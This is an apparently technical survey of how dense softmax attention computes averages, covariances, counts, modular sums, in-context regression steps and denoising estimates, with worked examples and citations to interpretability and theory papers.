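The attention weights sum to 1, so the mean gives each token's frequency but not its count. For example, "a b" and "a a b b" have the same mean. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, recover the length *n* with a marker token that occurs exactly once, so its share of the average is 1/*n*. Some tasks, such as comparing two counts, don't need the length. The construction in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) stores each count as a fraction of the text so far, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, compare the fractions. Both have the same denominator, so the larger fraction belongs to the larger count.

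### The mean plus a covariance

A head with small but unequal scores computes more than the mean. Replacing each exponential in the softmax with $1 + s_j$ gives a weight of about $\frac{1}{n}(1 + s_j - \bar s)$, the approximation used earlier for the flat row. Multiplying by the value vectors and summing gives

$$\sum_j a_j v_j \approx \bar v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)(v_j - \bar v)$$

Subtracting $\bar v$ in the last bracket changes nothing, because the deviations of the scores from their mean add up to zero. The second term is the covariance between scores and value vectors. A component of this covariance is positive if tokens with above-average scores tend to have above-average values in that component.

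Each score is $q \cdot k_j / \sqrt d$, so the covariance is also a matrix multiplied by the query:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar v)(k_j - \bar k)^{\top}\right] q$$

The matrix summarises the whole context, and the query determines which part of the summary the head returns. Suppose one component of the keys marks words about Anna and one component of the value vectors marks praise. If the query points along the first component, the head returns a number, computed from the whole context, that shows whether words about Anna are more approving than the rest of the text.

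This is almost linear attention, which builds the same kind of matrix without subtracting the means. Adding 1 to every score therefore adds the sum of all the value vectors to the output of linear attention, but doesn't change the output of softmax attention.

The covariance depends on tokens with below-average scores as much as on those with above-average scores, so dropping the low-scoring tokens distorts it. If scores and values follow a joint normal distribution and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, keeping only the top-scoring half of the tokens makes the correction to the mean about eight times as large as it should be.

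The next term in the expansion is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2 (v_j - \bar v)$$

The second-order term adds weight to tokens whose scores are far from the mean in either direction, because an exponential rises faster above the mean than it falls below it. The term is quadratic in the query, so no matrix built from the context alone can reproduce it. For scores of (1, 0, 0, 0), the first-order formula gives the first token 43.8% of the weight, adding the second-order term gives 48.4%, and the true figure is 47.5%. For the more peaked scores (5, 0, 0, 0), the first-order formula fails, giving the first token 119% of the weight and each of the others −6%.

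### When the formula is exact

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) studies prompts whose tokens are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. As the prompt length goes to infinity, the output of softmax attention becomes exactly a constant, determined by the mean, plus a linear function of the query, determined by the covariance. This holds however large the attention scores are.

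The proof is short. With infinitely many tokens, the head averages over the whole distribution after reweighting it by the exponential of the score. Let the token vectors *z* have mean *m* and covariance matrix $\Gamma$, and write the score as $u \cdot z$, where *u* depends on the query. The reweighted density is proportional to

$$e^{u \cdot z}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(z-m)^{\top}\Gamma^{-1}(z-m)} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(z-m-\Gamma u)^{\top}\Gamma^{-1}(z-m-\Gamma u)}$$

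Completing the square gives the right-hand side, a Gaussian of the same shape with its mean moved by $\Gamma u$. Before $W_O$ is applied, the head therefore returns $W_V m + W_V \Gamma u$. The first term is the mean value vector, and the second is the covariance between value vectors and scores. In the expansion, the second-order term vanishes because a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, and the higher-order terms cancel too. If $m$ is zero, linear attention with its sum divided by $n$ has the same limit.

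The larger the scores, the more tokens attention needs to get close to the limit. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the effective number of tokens approaches $n e^{-\sigma^2}$. An effective number of 100 requires about 270 tokens when $\sigma$ is 1 and about 810,000 when it is 3. So although the theorem allows scores of any size, it describes heads with dense patterns.

Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, study this rate for a wider class of distributions. For queries of limited size, they prove that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but with a constant that grows exponentially with the square of the scores' scale. If the scores grow without limit, so that the softmax picks out the maximum, the error for Gaussian tokens falls only like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving the error at a thousand tokens would require a trillion tokens.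 They also measure convergence in BERT and BigBird on real text, and find it slower than $1/\sqrt n$.

They also took a BigBird model trained to classify research papers and let each query attend to only a random sample of the keys. With a quarter of the keys, the model recovered most of its accuracy. A head that needed one particular token would usually have missed it, so most of what the classifier used must have been spread over many tokens or repeated in several places. But this is to be expected when classifying whole documents, and it may not hold for answering a question about one sentence.

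Boursier and Boyer trained single-layer models on in-context regression, in which a model infers a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. Softmax and linear attention became more alike as prompts grew, but linear attention had the lower error throughout. Duranthon and colleagues found that softmax attention had the lower error when only one token mattered. Theorists use the long-prompt limit mainly as a tool. *Attention-based PCA* (2026), for example, uses it to extend results about training from a linear operator to softmax attention.

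The theorem assumes that tokens are independent Gaussian draws, which is not true of text. More importantly, a long Gaussian sample contains no token that stands apart from the rest, so the theorem does not cover the case that a lookup head depends on, where a token does stand apart.

### A bag of tokens in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, contains heads that come close to this kind of averaging. Six of the twelve heads in its first layer share a broad pattern that fades over roughly the last 50 tokens. In these heads the score is approximately a sum of two parts, one for the position and one for the token at that position. Its exponential is therefore a product, and the weight on position *i* is

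$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, f(x_j)}$$

where the position factors $p_i$ sum to 1 and $f(x_i)$ depends on the token $x_i$. The current token affects both factors, but fairly weakly.

The denominator depends on the whole text, which normally makes a head hard to analyse. Here, however, it is an average over many tokens. If the tokens were independent, its variance would be the variance of *f* divided by the effective number of tokens in the position factors. In practice, it stays fairly steady within one kind of text. If the denominator is treated as constant, each token contributes a fixed vector that fades with distance. These contributions fade at similar rates in all six heads, so a token's six vectors can be added together. The heads' combined output to the residual stream is close to a bag of tokens, a record of which tokens occurred recently with almost no information about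 their order.

The approximation makes it possible to find neurons in the first feed-forward layer that respond to context, almost entirely from the model's parameters. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons receive a large contribution from at least one token, and most of these respond to a topic, a language or a sentiment. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English by adding up small pieces of evidence from spellings and references. The texts that activate it most are price lists full of £ signs, so anyone looking only at those texts would probably label it a currency neuron.

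The approximation is good but rough for a neuron that responds to religious texts. It follows the general course of the activation and mostly matches when the neuron fires, with errors of about 0.5 at individual tokens. The denominators vary most in two of the heads, one that favours keywords and one that favours very common words. Because the weights fade after about 50 tokens, the pattern stops spreading as the text grows, so these heads compute a statistic with a pattern that is broad but not strictly dense.

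### Two ways to count

In small models trained to count, attention and the feed-forward layer can split the computation in different ways. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to replace each token with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so that A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. Their main experiments used sequences of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32.

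In the solution called inventory-based counting, attention only averages the tokens, giving each the same weight. The feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron for each letter of the alphabet. For a B in the example, the average contains B with a coefficient of 3/6, and the residual stream adds 1 for the current token, making 1.5. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its letter's coefficient and outputs zero if the result is negative. Only the neuron for B has a positive output, 0.5, and multiplying it by the sequence length, 6, gives the count of 3.

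In relation-based counting, attention compares the current token with all the others, and one hidden neuron can be enough. But softmax weights sum to 1, so if a head attends only to copies of the current token, three copies average to the same vector as one. A start marker fixes this if it scores as high as a match and everything else scores far lower. The marker's weight is then 1/2 for one copy and 1/4 for three. Behrens and colleagues found that trained models did use the marker's weight to count, and one model with two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy.

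Softmax models without a marker came close to perfect accuracy only when they had at least one hidden neuron per letter, as inventory-based counting requires. They still gave matching and non-matching tokens different weights, which on its own would suggest that they count by comparison.

Pooling also needs enough dimensions to keep the tokens apart. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, prove that uniform attention gives exact counts for every token if the model has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the dimension, some inputs produce an error of order $\sqrt n$ or more, because the tokens' directions overlap. They trained small transformers and saw accuracy drop at the predicted threshold. They also tested Gemini and Gemma models, which counted well with two distinct tokens and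 worse as the vocabulary grew.

Behrens and colleagues nevertheless found small models that counted almost perfectly with fewer dimensions than letters. The two results are compatible because counts are whole numbers, so a model can tolerate some overlap before it rounds to the wrong count. This tolerance shrinks as sequences get longer.

A model can also avoid the overlap by attending only to matches. Yehudai and colleagues show that its feed-forward layer must then recover the count from an attention weight that varies inversely with it, and that the layer width needed to do this grows in proportion to the length of the text.

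### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 59. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around several circles, with *a* at angle *wa* on each circle, where *w* is fixed for that circle. They could then use either of two algorithms.

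The clock algorithm adds the angles using trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

It needs to multiply something about *a* by something about *b*. Attention can do this, because a weight that depends on one token multiplies the value vector of another. With constant weights it can only add, and the average of the two points is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

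The average lies on a line at half the total angle, but the factor in front can be negative and put it on the opposite side of the centre. For a given answer, the averages therefore fall in two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name "pizza". The feed-forward layer can finish the calculation with absolute values, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, which removes the ambiguity of sign and doubles the angle. The network's score for a candidate answer *c* is then roughly

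$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The clock algorithm lacks the first factor, so the factor can be used to tell the two algorithms apart. In a network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, against 75% for the clock formula. The factor also weakens the pizza algorithm when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre and holds little information. The network combines circles with different spacings, which reduces this problem. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

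They then trained networks whose attention was a fixed mixture of a learned pattern and a constant one. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm. In wider networks, the clock algorithm appeared only at a higher share of learned attention, perhaps because their feed-forward layers could do more of the computation.

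*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two networks use versions of one algorithm, an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single one out. The networks still differ in where the nonlinear step takes place, which under constant attention has to be the feed-forward layer.

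### One token in a thousand

The main objection to the statistics view is that a single token has little effect on an average over a long context. Under uniform attention, replacing one of *n* tokens moves the mean by only 1/*n* of the difference between the old and new value vectors. In a thousand-token contract, replacing one token with "not" moves the mean by only a thousandth of that difference, even though it can reverse the contract's meaning.

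Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that something similar holds for every softmax transformer with fixed parameters, whatever its patterns look like. The argument goes layer by layer:

1. Fixed parameters keep every score between some −*A* and *A*, so no weight can exceed $e^{2A}/(n-1)$.
2. If one input token changes, the first layer's output at any other position therefore changes by at most a constant times 1/*n*.
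3. In the next layer, the changed position has changed a lot but gets a weight of order 1/*n*. The other positions may get most of the weight, but they have each changed by only order 1/*n*.
4. Repeating this for a fixed number of layers makes the constant larger and leaves the 1/*n*.

The proof also assumes that the feed-forward layers are smooth enough to limit how much they magnify small differences. Parity is the task most affected, because flipping any bit changes the right answer but barely changes the model's output. The model's predictions therefore approach chance as strings get longer.

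Hahn cautions that the result is asymptotic and that a large enough transformer could be perfect up to any chosen length. With *A* = 5, for example, the theorem doesn't limit a single weight until the text has more than 22,000 tokens. It is as much a problem for lookup as for averaging, since it implies that any fixed head can't concentrate on a single token once the text is long enough. Chiang and Cholak found this in practice with a task that only requires checking whether the first bit is a one. Models trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance at length 1,000, and multiplying the scores by log *n* fixed the problem.

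One reply is that a small difference can still determine the output. Chiang and Cholak construct a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly for strings of any length. The first head averages uniformly over the string to compute *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of ones and *n* is the length. The feed-forward layer then marks the position *i* where *i*/*n* equals *k*/*n*. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position, and therefore *k*, is odd or even. The implemented model made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. But its margin shrinks like $1/n^2$, to around a millionth at that length, so it gives the right answer a probability barely above one half.

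Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed spread, can restore the model's confidence by turning a tiny margin into a large one. Chiang and Cholak prove that a transformer with layer normalisation can be arbitrarily confident on strings of any length. The proof requires exact rescaling, but real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the model's confidence again fell as strings grew.

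Numerical precision sets another limit. Telling *k*/*n* from (*k* + 1)/*n* takes only roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, but common number formats are coarse. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 has steps of 1/256, so the fractions for 600 and 601 ones in a thousand round to the same value when each is stored as a single number.

The more serious question is whether training finds such solutions. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that the 1/*n* bound makes transformers look weaker than they are, because it wrongly suggests that reading the first bit should be hard to learn. They instead use average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the average number of bits per string that would each change the answer if flipped.

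| Function of a string of *n* bits | Average sensitivity | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/*n* | No obstacle predicted |
| First bit | 1 | Easy, though longer strings can cause errors |
| Majority | About $\sqrt n$ | Carries over well to longer strings |
| Parity | *n* | Very hard, and fails on longer strings |

The mean is fractional because the general definition uses squared changes in the output. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, tiny random changes to its parameters substantially alter its predictions on long inputs. The parity construction behaves this way. Its accuracy fluctuated widely when Chiang and Cholak varied the one parameter responsible for computing *k*/*n*. None of the transformers they trained learned parity.

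A uniform average can support an exact count, but a model that relies on the last digit of that count is hard to train. The objection therefore has little force against computing majorities, topics and writing styles, which seldom depend on the last digit.

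## How dense attention solves in-context regression and denoising

Attention can also predict a new case from the examples in a prompt by averaging over the whole context. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for linear regression. The prompt lists pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_L, y_L)$, followed by a new input $x_q$ without a label. Each input $x_j$ is a vector of *d* numbers, and every label follows the same rule, $y_j = w \cdot x_j$ plus a little noise. The coefficients *w* change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't store them in its parameters and has to infer them from the pairs.

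One step of gradient descent already gives a usable answer. Starting from the guess $w = 0$, the step moves the guess in the direction that reduces the squared error on the pairs fastest. With a learning rate $\eta$, it gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_j y_j\, x_j, \qquad \hat y = \hat w \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{L}\sum_j (x_j \cdot x_q)\, y_j$$

The last expression is linear attention, with $x_j \cdot x_q$ as the score of a pair and $y_j$ as its value. Von Oswald and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers with linear attention learn to predict this way. A softmax head can't compute the formula directly, because its weights are all positive and an input that points away from $x_q$ needs a negative weight.

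### Heads that pair up

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax transformers on this task, with one to four heads and no feed-forward layer. Each prompt had 40 input-label pairs, and the inputs were five-dimensional with standard normal entries. The labels had a variance of 1 before noise, and the noise had a variance of 0.1. Each token held an input and its label side by side, with a zero in place of the missing label. Training started from random parameters and ran for 500,000 steps on fresh prompts.

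Each head ended up with only two numbers that mattered. Its query and key matrices compared inputs coordinate by coordinate and ignored the labels, so the score was $\omega\, x_j \cdot x_q$. The product of the two matrices was therefore diagonal, with the same value $\omega$ in every diagonal entry for the inputs. Its value and output matrices did the opposite, carrying over only the label, multiplied by $\mu$. With several heads, the prediction is

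$$\hat y = \sum_h \mu_h \sum_j a_j(\omega_h)\, y_j, \qquad a_j(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega\, x_j \cdot x_q}}{\sum_m e^{\omega\, x_m \cdot x_q}}$$

The key-query scale $\omega$ is the head's inverse temperature, and $\mu$ is its output scale. The table gives their trained values. The last column shows the result of the previous section's formula for normally distributed scores, applied to a new input of typical length.

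| Trained head | Key-query scale | Output scale | Effective number of tokens, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only head in its model | 0.52 | 1.42 | About 10 |
| Positive head of a pair | 0.13 | 3.5 | About 37 |
| Negative head of a pair | −0.13 | −3.5 | About 37 |

The positive head gives slightly more weight to inputs that resemble $x_q$, and the negative head gives slightly more to inputs that point away from it. Both patterns are close to uniform. For a typical new input, most of the weights lie between 1.4% and 4.2%, compared with 2.5% for every pair in a uniform pattern.

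Models with three or four heads learned almost the same predictor as the model with two. In one four-head model, two negative heads together balanced a single positive head, and the fourth head faded to zero. The active heads always had key-query scales of nearly the same magnitude, and the output scales always summed to about zero.

To explain this, He and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the expected squared error, with $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance:

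$$1 + \sigma^2 - 2\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h + \sum_{h,g}\mu_h\mu_g\left(\omega_h\omega_g + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\,e^{d\,\omega_h\omega_g}\right)$$

The term $-2\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h$ lowers the error when a head's output scale $\mu_h$ and key-query scale $\omega_h$ have the same sign, so training pushes them towards the same sign. When the key-query scales are small, the exponential is close to 1 and adds about $(1+\sigma^2)(\sum_h \mu_h)^2/L$ to the error. This error comes from random variation in the average label, which every head adds to the prediction in proportion to its output scale. It disappears only if the output scales sum to zero.

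Once the signs and the cancellation are in place, the error keeps falling slowly as the key-query scales shrink and the output scales grow to compensate. According to the formula, the error is lowest in the limit where the attention patterns become exactly uniform and the output scales become infinite. Training stops well short of this limit, in a long, nearly flat valley of the error. It reached a key-query scale of 0.127, for which the formula gives a best output scale of 3.47, close to the trained value of 3.50.

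The exponential in softmax isn't essential. He et al. replaced it with other functions that are approximately linear and increasing near zero, such as $1 + \tanh$, while still normalizing the weights to sum to 1. The same opposing heads appeared, and the learning rates implied by their scales were all between 0.88 and 1.01.

### Why the difference is a gradient step

Let $A(\omega)$ be the weighted average of the labels at key-query scale $\omega$. As a power series, it is

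$$A(\omega) = \bar y + c_1\omega + c_2\omega^2 + c_3\omega^3 + \dots$$

The first term is the plain average of the labels. The coefficient $c_1$ comes from the covariance between scores and values, and $c_2$ from the squared deviations of the scores, as in the general expansion in the previous section. A pair of heads with key-query scales $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ and output scales $\mu$ and $-\mu$ computes

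$$\hat y = \mu\big[A(\gamma) - A(-\gamma)\big] = 2\mu\big(c_1\gamma + c_3\gamma^3 + \dots\big)$$

Changing the sign of $\omega$ leaves every even power unchanged, so the subtraction removes $\bar y$, $c_2$ and all the other even terms, and it doubles the odd ones. If $\gamma$ is small, the cubic term is negligible. Writing out $c_1$ gives

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{L}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

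This is one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of $2\mu\gamma$. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent because, unlike the ordinary step, it first subtracts the average input, $\bar x$. When the inputs have mean zero and the prompt is long, $\bar x$ is close to zero and the two steps are nearly the same. The trained pair had a learning rate of 0.887, compared with the optimum of 0.879 given by the approximate formula.

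Suppose the prompt contains the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the rule is $y = 2x$, and the new input is 1.5. Let the key-query scales be 0.1 and −0.1 and the output scales 2 and −2.

| Input | Label | Score, positive head | Weight, positive head | Weight, negative head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

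The positive head's average label is 0.739 and the negative head's is −0.739. The difference, 1.477, multiplied by the output scale of 2, gives a prediction of 2.95. A gradient step with learning rate $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ would give exactly the true answer, 3, so the missing 0.05 comes from the cubic and higher odd terms.

This prompt is symmetric about zero, so the even terms vanish without any subtraction, and a single positive head with an output scale of 4 would also predict 2.95. Without the pair at −2, the average label is 1.33. The single head multiplies that average by 4 along with everything else and predicts 7.12. The two heads cancel the average and predict 1.85, which is much closer to the correct value of 3 but still poor. The remaining error comes from using a single step with a fixed learning rate. Removing the pair reduced the spread of the inputs, so the learning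 rate of 0.4 that suited the full prompt is now too small. A proper regression would find the slope of 2 exactly.

### How good the prediction is

For prompts of 40 pairs, the approximate formula gives a lowest error of about 0.37 with one head and 0.22 with two. Noise in the missing label accounts for 0.1 of each, so the second head reduces the remaining error from 0.27 to 0.12.

He and colleagues describe the multi-head model as nearly optimal up to a proportional factor. The best possible method for this task is ridge regression, which fits all the pairs at once and penalises large coefficients by an amount that depends on the noise. Its error is about 0.115. For long prompts and many dimensions, they prove a bound that puts the gradient step's error at no more than 2.1 times the optimal error at these settings, and the actual ratio is about 1.9. But both errors include the same 0.1 of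 noise. After subtracting that noise, the two heads' error is about eight times that of ridge regression. Without noise, ridge regression could recover *w* exactly from 40 pairs, while one gradient step would still have an error of about 0.11.

Softmax attention has a clear advantage on prompts longer than those in training. He and colleagues trained models on prompts of 40 pairs and tested them on prompts of up to 100. The softmax models' errors kept falling as pairs were added, with one head or several, but the error of linear attention began to rise after 40. Linear attention uses the same scaling at every length, as in single-location regression, so 100 pairs make its sum 2.5 times too large. When Boursier and Boyer tested at the training length, linear attention had the lower error, so softmax's advantage depends on the change of length.

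When neighbouring coordinates of the inputs were correlated, the two heads still had opposite signs, but their learned key-query matrices were no longer diagonal. The matrices were close to a multiple of the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, with a correction for the finite number of pairs. Multiplying a gradient step by such an inverse, called preconditioning, keeps the step from overshooting in directions where the inputs vary a lot. The correction matters little for long prompts, and He and colleagues conjecture but do not prove its exact form.

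### Several rules in one prompt

In another experiment, each input had two labels, produced by different rules. The first rule used coordinates 1 to 4 of a six-dimensional input and the second used coordinates 3 to 6. With four heads, one opposing pair handled each task and ignored the coordinates that task didn't need. With two heads, a single pair handled both tasks and gave slightly more weight to the two shared coordinates.

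With three heads, the model still computed both gradient steps. One head acted as a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second, and every head contributed to both answers. He and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that a model stores more functions than it has separate parts for. This model had three heads for two tasks, although they describe superposition in their introduction as arising when there are more tasks than heads. The single-head model, which did have fewer heads than tasks, used the same attention weights for both labels.

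Three heads are enough for two tasks. When scores are small, each task's predictor is a weighted sum of the heads' key-query scales. The weights are that task's output scales, and they must sum to zero. With two heads, this condition leaves only one independent combination, so both tasks get the same predictor up to a constant factor. A third head adds a second independent combination, so each task can have its own. By the same count, *N* tasks with unrelated sets of coordinates would need *N* + 1 heads, rather than the 2*N* needed if each task had its own pair.

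### One head as kernel regression

A single-head model has no second head to subtract. With a very small key-query scale, it would need a large output scale to get the slope right, and this would magnify any nonzero average the labels have by chance. Training therefore produces a larger key-query scale, which gives more weight to examples whose inputs are similar to the new one. Chen and colleagues derived an ideal scale of $1/\sqrt d$ in 2024, which is 0.45 for five dimensions, and He and colleagues measured 0.52.

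Statisticians know this kind of prediction as kernel regression. It estimates the label of a new input as an average of known labels, with weights that fall with distance according to a function called the kernel. The bandwidth *h* determines how quickly they fall. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, set out the correspondence with attention for keys and queries of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\,k\cdot q$, so a Gaussian kernel gives

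$$e^{-\|k-q\|^2/2h^2} = e^{-1/h^2}\, e^{\,k\cdot q/h^2}$$

The factor $e^{-1/h^2}$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized, leaving softmax attention with an inverse temperature of $1/h^2$. A narrow bandwidth therefore gives a sparse pattern that returns the nearest neighbour's label, while a wide one gives nearly the plain average of the labels. Dividing scores by the usual $\sqrt d$ corresponds to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$.

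The correspondence is exact only if all keys have the same length. Otherwise softmax attention gives extra weight to longer keys. In the worked example, the inputs 1 and 2 are equally far from 1.5, so a Gaussian kernel would weight them equally, but the positive head gives them weights of 0.28 and 0.33. Negative heads fit the description even less well because their weights increase with distance.

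He and colleagues present the gap between one head and two as a difference in kind, which is too strong for their own data. They say a single head learns a nonparametric estimator, which assumes no particular form for the rule, while several heads learn a parametric one, which assumes the rule is linear. But with Gaussian inputs, as the previous section showed, a single softmax head also becomes exactly linear in the query as the prompt grows. In that limit, the trained single head would return 0.74 times the right answer, the product of its two scales, and the trained pair would return 0.89 times the right answer.

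Boursier and Boyer prove that one softmax head can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error if it trains on long enough prompts from a suitable starting point. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that, as the prompt grows, the output of one head points in the same direction as a single gradient step on the expected error, though its length can depend on the query. In the approximate error formula, the error above the noise falls in proportion to *d*/*L* for both one head and two, but the single head's is larger by a factor that approaches *e*, about 2.7. This suggests that two heads mainly reduce the number of examples needed, but the comparison isn't rigorous because the proof behind the formula allows approximation errors that are too large.

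### Kernels with finite reach

Gaussian kernels give every key some weight, however distant. Statisticians also use kernels that drop to exactly zero beyond a certain distance, and Santos and colleagues show that several sparse replacements for the softmax correspond to these kernels.

Sparsemax, the simplest case, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. The corresponding Epanechnikov kernel gives a key the weight $1 - \|k-q\|^2/h^2$, or zero if that is negative. For vectors of length 1, this weight is linear in $k \cdot q$ wherever it is positive, as in sparsemax. Choosing the threshold amounts to choosing the bandwidth $h$, so sparsemax uses a separate bandwidth for each query.

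| Attention weights | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Softmax | Gaussian, with unlimited reach |
| 4/3-entmax | $(1 - \|k-q\|^2/h^2)^3$ within reach, zero beyond |
| 1.5-entmax | $(1 - \|k-q\|^2/h^2)^2$ within reach, zero beyond |
| Sparsemax | $1 - \|k-q\|^2/h^2$ within reach, zero beyond |
| Softmax over the top *k* scores | Gaussian, cut off after the *k*-th nearest key |

The entmax functions form a family between softmax and sparsemax. Raising the power in the kernel softens its edge, and as the power goes to infinity, the kernel becomes Gaussian and entmax becomes softmax. Using the sparsemax kernel with a fixed bandwidth gives normalised ReLU attention, which fails when no key lies within the bandwidth because the weights are then zero divided by zero.

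Santos and colleagues argue for finite reach because they are concerned that many weak contributions from irrelevant tokens dilute the relevant ones. In the regression task, the computation needs the weak contributions. Sparsemax turns the positive head's scores in the worked example into weights of 0, 0.08, 0.38 and 0.53, which are much more uneven than the softmax weights. It would give nonzero weight to only about 7 of 40 examples if the scores were as spread out as those of the trained pair.

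A model trained with sparsemax could avoid this by making its scores smaller. As long as every token gets nonzero weight, the sparsemax weight is exactly $1/n + s_j - \bar s$, so two opposing heads would compute the debiased gradient step with no cubic error. But this requires every score to be less than 1/*n* below the mean, a margin that shrinks as the prompt grows.

### Removing noise from a vector

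*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studies a task that, unlike regression, has no labels in the prompt. The prompt contains 500 vectors from an unknown distribution, followed by one more vector from the same distribution with random noise added. The model has to recover the clean version of the last vector, which it can't look up because it isn't in the prompt.

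The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all possible clean vectors weighted by their probability given the noisy one. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the probability of a clean vector *x* given the noisy vector $\tilde x$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{-\|x-\tilde x\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common *x* is in the distribution. If all clean vectors have the same length, the exponential simplifies to $e^{\,x\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2}$ times a constant. The model doesn't know $p(x)$, but the prompt contains samples from it. Averaging over those samples with weights proportional to $e^{\,x_j\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2}$ is softmax attention with an inverse temperature of $1/\sigma^2$. Smart and colleagues prove that its output converges to the best possible prediction as the prompt grows, for any distribution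 of equal-length vectors. More noise calls for a lower inverse temperature and a denser pattern.

They trained single attention layers on three families of distributions, all in 16 dimensions.

| Clean vectors | Best prediction | Trained softmax layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian points in a random 8-dimensional subspace | Project the noisy vector onto the subspace and shrink it to two thirds | Product of the two scales about 0.31, against an ideal of 1/3 |
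| Points on a sphere of radius 1 in a random subspace | Average over the sphere, weighted by $e^{\,x\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2}$ | Error close to the lowest possible, with scales that differ somewhat from the ideal |
| Eight narrow clusters with random centres at distance 1 from the origin | Weighted average of the centres, mixed with one sixth of the noisy vector | Output scale about 1, key-query scale about 5.1 |

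In each case the trained matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, so one key-query scale and one output scale again describe the whole layer. The training set had only 800 prompts, each with a new subspace, sphere or set of cluster centres. A linear-attention layer trained on 8-dimensional subspaces also worked on subspaces of other dimensions if the prompt was long enough, with a mild loss of accuracy. The layers had therefore learned a procedure that infers the distribution from the prompt.

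The subspace task is another version of the gradient step. Averaging $x_j\,(x_j\cdot\tilde x)$ over the prompt multiplies the noisy vector by an estimate of the covariance matrix, which is a scaled projection onto the subspace. Linear attention does exactly this, and the product of its two scales was 0.327. The softmax layer reached a similar error with a smaller key-query scale, 0.194, and a larger output scale, 1.607. A single softmax head can't cancel the average of the prompt vectors, but that average is close to zero here. In this setting, the best prediction has an expected squared error of about 5.3, compared with 16 for either returning the noisy vector unchanged or returning zero.

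In the cluster task, the ideal key-query scale would be 10 if the clusters had no width. The trained scale was only 5.1, partly because the clusters' own spread adds to the noise. The layer averages the many tokens around a likely centre, giving them similar weights. Linear attention did worse than softmax attention on clusters but about as well on spheres.

The sphere task only loosely determines how dense the attention pattern is. At the ideal inverse temperature of 10, the effective number of tokens for a typical noisy vector is only about 6 of 500. A heat map would show a few bright spots, but the pattern is dense by definition because the effective number grows in proportion to the prompt length. Smart and colleagues found that lowering the key-query scale, which flattens the pattern, hardly changes the error if the output scale is raised as well. Linear attention, which corresponds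 to the flat extreme, predicts about as well.

Each trained softmax layer performs one step of the Hopfield network update, starting from the noisy vector. Smart and colleagues show that repeating the step can make the prediction worse, because the state may drift to a distant fixed point that doesn't depend on where it started. A single step is best because it stops at the average instead of retrieving a stored vector exactly.

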